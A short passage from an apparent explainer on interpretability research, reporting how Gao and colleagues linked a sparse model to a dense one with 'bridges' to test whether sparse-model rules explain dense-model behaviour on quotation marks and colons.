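Craven objected that rules from a specially trained network do not explain the network people actually use, and that objection still applies. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to answer it by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted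 string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.
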